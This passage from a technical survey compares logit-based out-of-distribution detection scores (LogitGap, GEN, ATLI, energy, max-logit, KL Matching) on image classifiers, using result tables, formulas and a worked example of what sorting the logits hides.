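| ImageNet | CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 78.8 | 64.6 |

On CIFAR-10, LogitGap gains 13 points over max-logit, but max-softmax already gains 11. The AUROC hardly changes, rising from 0.899 for max-logit to 0.906 for LogitGap. On CLIP, the gain depends on the network. It is 8 points on ViT-L/14, the largest network, but there is no gain on the smaller ViT-B/32, where LogitGap and max-logit both miss 80.1%.

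Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Shadows*, later ran the three scores on ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers, including one for ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. Their percentages of missed outliers were:

| ID data | Outliers | LogitGap | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
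| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.7 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 55.2 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8 | 59.8 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 32.9 | 34.0 | 34.8 |

The large gain on CIFAR-10 is gone, which may be due to the usual training method. Each training step pushes some logits up and others down by amounts that cancel, leaving the sum of the last layer's weight vectors unchanged. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, then shrinks that sum towards zero. After enough training, the logits add up to nearly the same number for every image. Subtracting their average therefore shifts every image's score by nearly the same amount, and LogitGap with $N = K$ ranks images almost exactly as max-logit does.

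The sum evidently did vary in the CIFAR-10 network of Liang and colleagues. Their averages imply that the ten logits add up to about 8 for CIFAR-10 images and 13 for images of house numbers, a difference LogitGap can use. The 5-point gain on near outliers for ImageNet-200 is harder to explain, because the formula in *Mining the Shadows* includes every logit. Either the sum still varied in that network or the code dropped the lowest logits.

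### Earlier scores on sorted probabilities

LogitGap's closest ancestors sort the softmax probabilities instead of the logits. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, use a generalised entropy, which is low when the classifier is nearly certain:

$$S_{\text{GEN}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\big(1-p_{(m)}\big)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1,\; M = 100.$$

The small exponent makes the score sensitive to tiny probabilities. It turns 0.001 into about 0.50 and 0.000001 into about 0.25, so a thousandfold difference in probability becomes a factor of two. If 900 of 1,000 classes each had a probability of 0.000001, they would add about 226 to the sum and outweigh the other 100 classes. GEN therefore keeps only the 100 largest probabilities.

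GEN's average AUROC over six ImageNet networks and four outlier sets was 0.857, compared with 0.819 for max-logit and 0.801 for energy. Energy scored slightly higher than GEN on one of the networks, a vision transformer. The supplement to *GEN* also reports results for energy computed from only the largest logits. Including more logits made energy worse on most networks, but not on the vision transformer.

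*Investigation of out-of-distribution detection across various models and training methodologies* (2024) introduced TRIM, which uses only the probabilities ranked roughly 6th to 15th. In a later comparison on ImageNet, TRIM missed 63% of outliers on average, compared with 55% for max-logit.

### Adaptive top-k logit integration

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) found that the logit ranks useful for detecting outliers differ between networks. In one network, the 190th-largest logit separated familiar images from outliers about as well as the largest did, while the 350th hardly separated them at all.

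Their method, ATLI, therefore picks a set of ranks $R$ for each network and adds those logits to the largest one:

$$S_{\text{ATLI}} = -\Big(\hat z_{(1)} + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} s_i\, \hat z_{(i)}\Big), \qquad \hat z_{(i)} = \frac{z_{(i)} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $i$-th largest logit over training images. The setup has three steps:

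1. Make artificial outliers. Half are even blends of two training images from different classes, and half are unlikely feature vectors drawn from a Gaussian fitted to all the training features.
2. Measure how well each rank separates training images from artificial outliers, using AUROC minus the missed detection rate, and keep the best 10% of ranks.
3. Set the sign $s_i$ to +1 if training images have the higher average at rank $i$, and to −1 otherwise.

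The signs matter because higher values of the lower logits can indicate either in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs, depending on the network. On ResNet-50d, a variant of ResNet-50, a negative sign works better, and max-softmax, which in effect subtracts the other logits, beats energy, which adds them. On MobileNetV3, a small network, a positive sign works better and energy beats max-softmax. LogitGap always subtracts the lower logits, so it may do badly on networks like MobileNetV3.

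The percentages of outliers missed, averaged over six outlier sets for ImageNet, were:

| Network | Max-logit | Energy | GEN | ATLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 80.3 | 86.1 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| MobileNetV3 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 69.9 | 65.4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 47.4 | 44.3 |
| ViT | 39.9 | 40.9 | 33.6 | 32.3 |
| Swin | 47.9 | 48.7 | 45.6 | 44.0 |
| Eva | 36.6 | 34.8 | 30.9 | 29.4 |

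ATLI beats max-logit on all six networks and energy on five. Using a few extra ranks gave a large improvement over max-logit, but adding more worsened detection on almost every network.

### What sorting hides

Input E has logits (10, −4, 4, −5, −5), the same numbers as C but with truck in second place instead of dog. For ATLI, suppose that training images average 10, −3 and −4 at ranks 1, 3 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 2, and that the method has selected ranks 3 and 4 with negative signs. The arrows show which direction means more familiar:

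| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit ↑ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average gap, all logits ↑ | 12.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| GEN, all probabilities ↓ | 1.79 | 2.47 | 1.79 |
| ATLI, sign reversed ↑ | 0.5 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean distance to C ↓ | 0 | 11.6 | 11.3 |

The three newer scores flag D as unusual, but they have the same symmetry as max-logit, so they can't distinguish E from C. If C is a stored training example, k-NN gives E an outlier score almost as high as D's.

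Denipitiyage and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the order of the classes might help. In their model, an outlier shares some distinctive features with one class but lacks the features that this class shares with similar classes. For a simple linear classifier, the lower-ranked classes are then in reverse order on average, so an outlier mistaken for a cat would tend to have a higher logit for truck than for dog. They add that noise can obscure this signal in an ordinary network. The model also doesn't cover outliers that share features with both cats and dogs, like the foxes in the earlier example.

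KL Matching, an older score by Hendrycks and colleagues, does use the order. For each class, it averages the predicted probabilities over training images, then measures how far a new prediction lies from the closest of these averages. In the tests of Liu, Lochman and Zach, it nearly matched GEN, with an average AUROC of 0.851. But on the ResNet-50 classifiers of Liang and colleagues, it missed 57% of outliers for ImageNet and 74% for CIFAR-100, while max-logit missed 50% and 56%.

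Ignoring class identity can also help detectors that, unlike k-NN, learn from labelled outliers. In Lee and Kang's tests on unseen ImageNet outliers, a detector fitted to 13 random combinations of the class distances had an AUROC of 0.885 when the distances were sorted and 0.637 when they were in class order.

### Which data the settings come from

These scores need far less tuning than k-NN or an OC-SVM, but they do need some:

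| Score | What it needs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GEN | $M$ and $\gamma$ | Results on test outliers |
| LogitGap, simple rule | Share of logits to keep | Results on test outliers |
| LogitGap, adaptive rule | $N$ | 100 ID images and artificial outliers |
| ATLI | Ranks, signs, means and standard deviations | Training images and artificial outliers |

Liu, Lochman and Zach checked their settings on two further sets of scenes. GEN's lead over max-softmax shrank from 4.2 to 0.8 AUROC points, while its lead over max-logit fell only from 3.9 to 3.2. The new scenes may have suited max-softmax better, but GEN's lead would also shrink if the settings had favoured the first four sets.

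Artificial outliers avoid the need for test outliers, but a poor choice can make the detector miss most outliers. When Shijo and colleagues used only the Gaussian samples, ATLI missed 95% of outliers on ResNet-50d and did worse than max-logit on average. With both kinds of artificial outliers, 1,000 training images worked about as well as 100,000. On MobileNetV3, a fixed band from rank 10 to rank 80 missed 61% of outliers, compared with 65% for the adaptive choice, but Shijo and colleagues picked the fixed band after looking at results on real outliers.

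Settings can also depend on the classifier's training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which covers 56 ImageNet models, warns that detectors' default settings usually suit one standard training recipe and can bias comparisons across other recipes.

Neither Liang and colleagues nor Shijo and colleagues report results for k-NN. *RankOOD* has GEN next to k-NN on features, with these AUROCs on near outliers:

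| ID data | GEN | k-NN on features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.813 | 0.802 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.837 | 0.816 |

k-NN leads with ten classes and GEN leads with more, which resembles the pattern that Guarrera and colleagues found for k-NN and energy on logits. But k-NN reads features here, so the comparison doesn't show whether it could beat GEN or LogitGap on the same logits.
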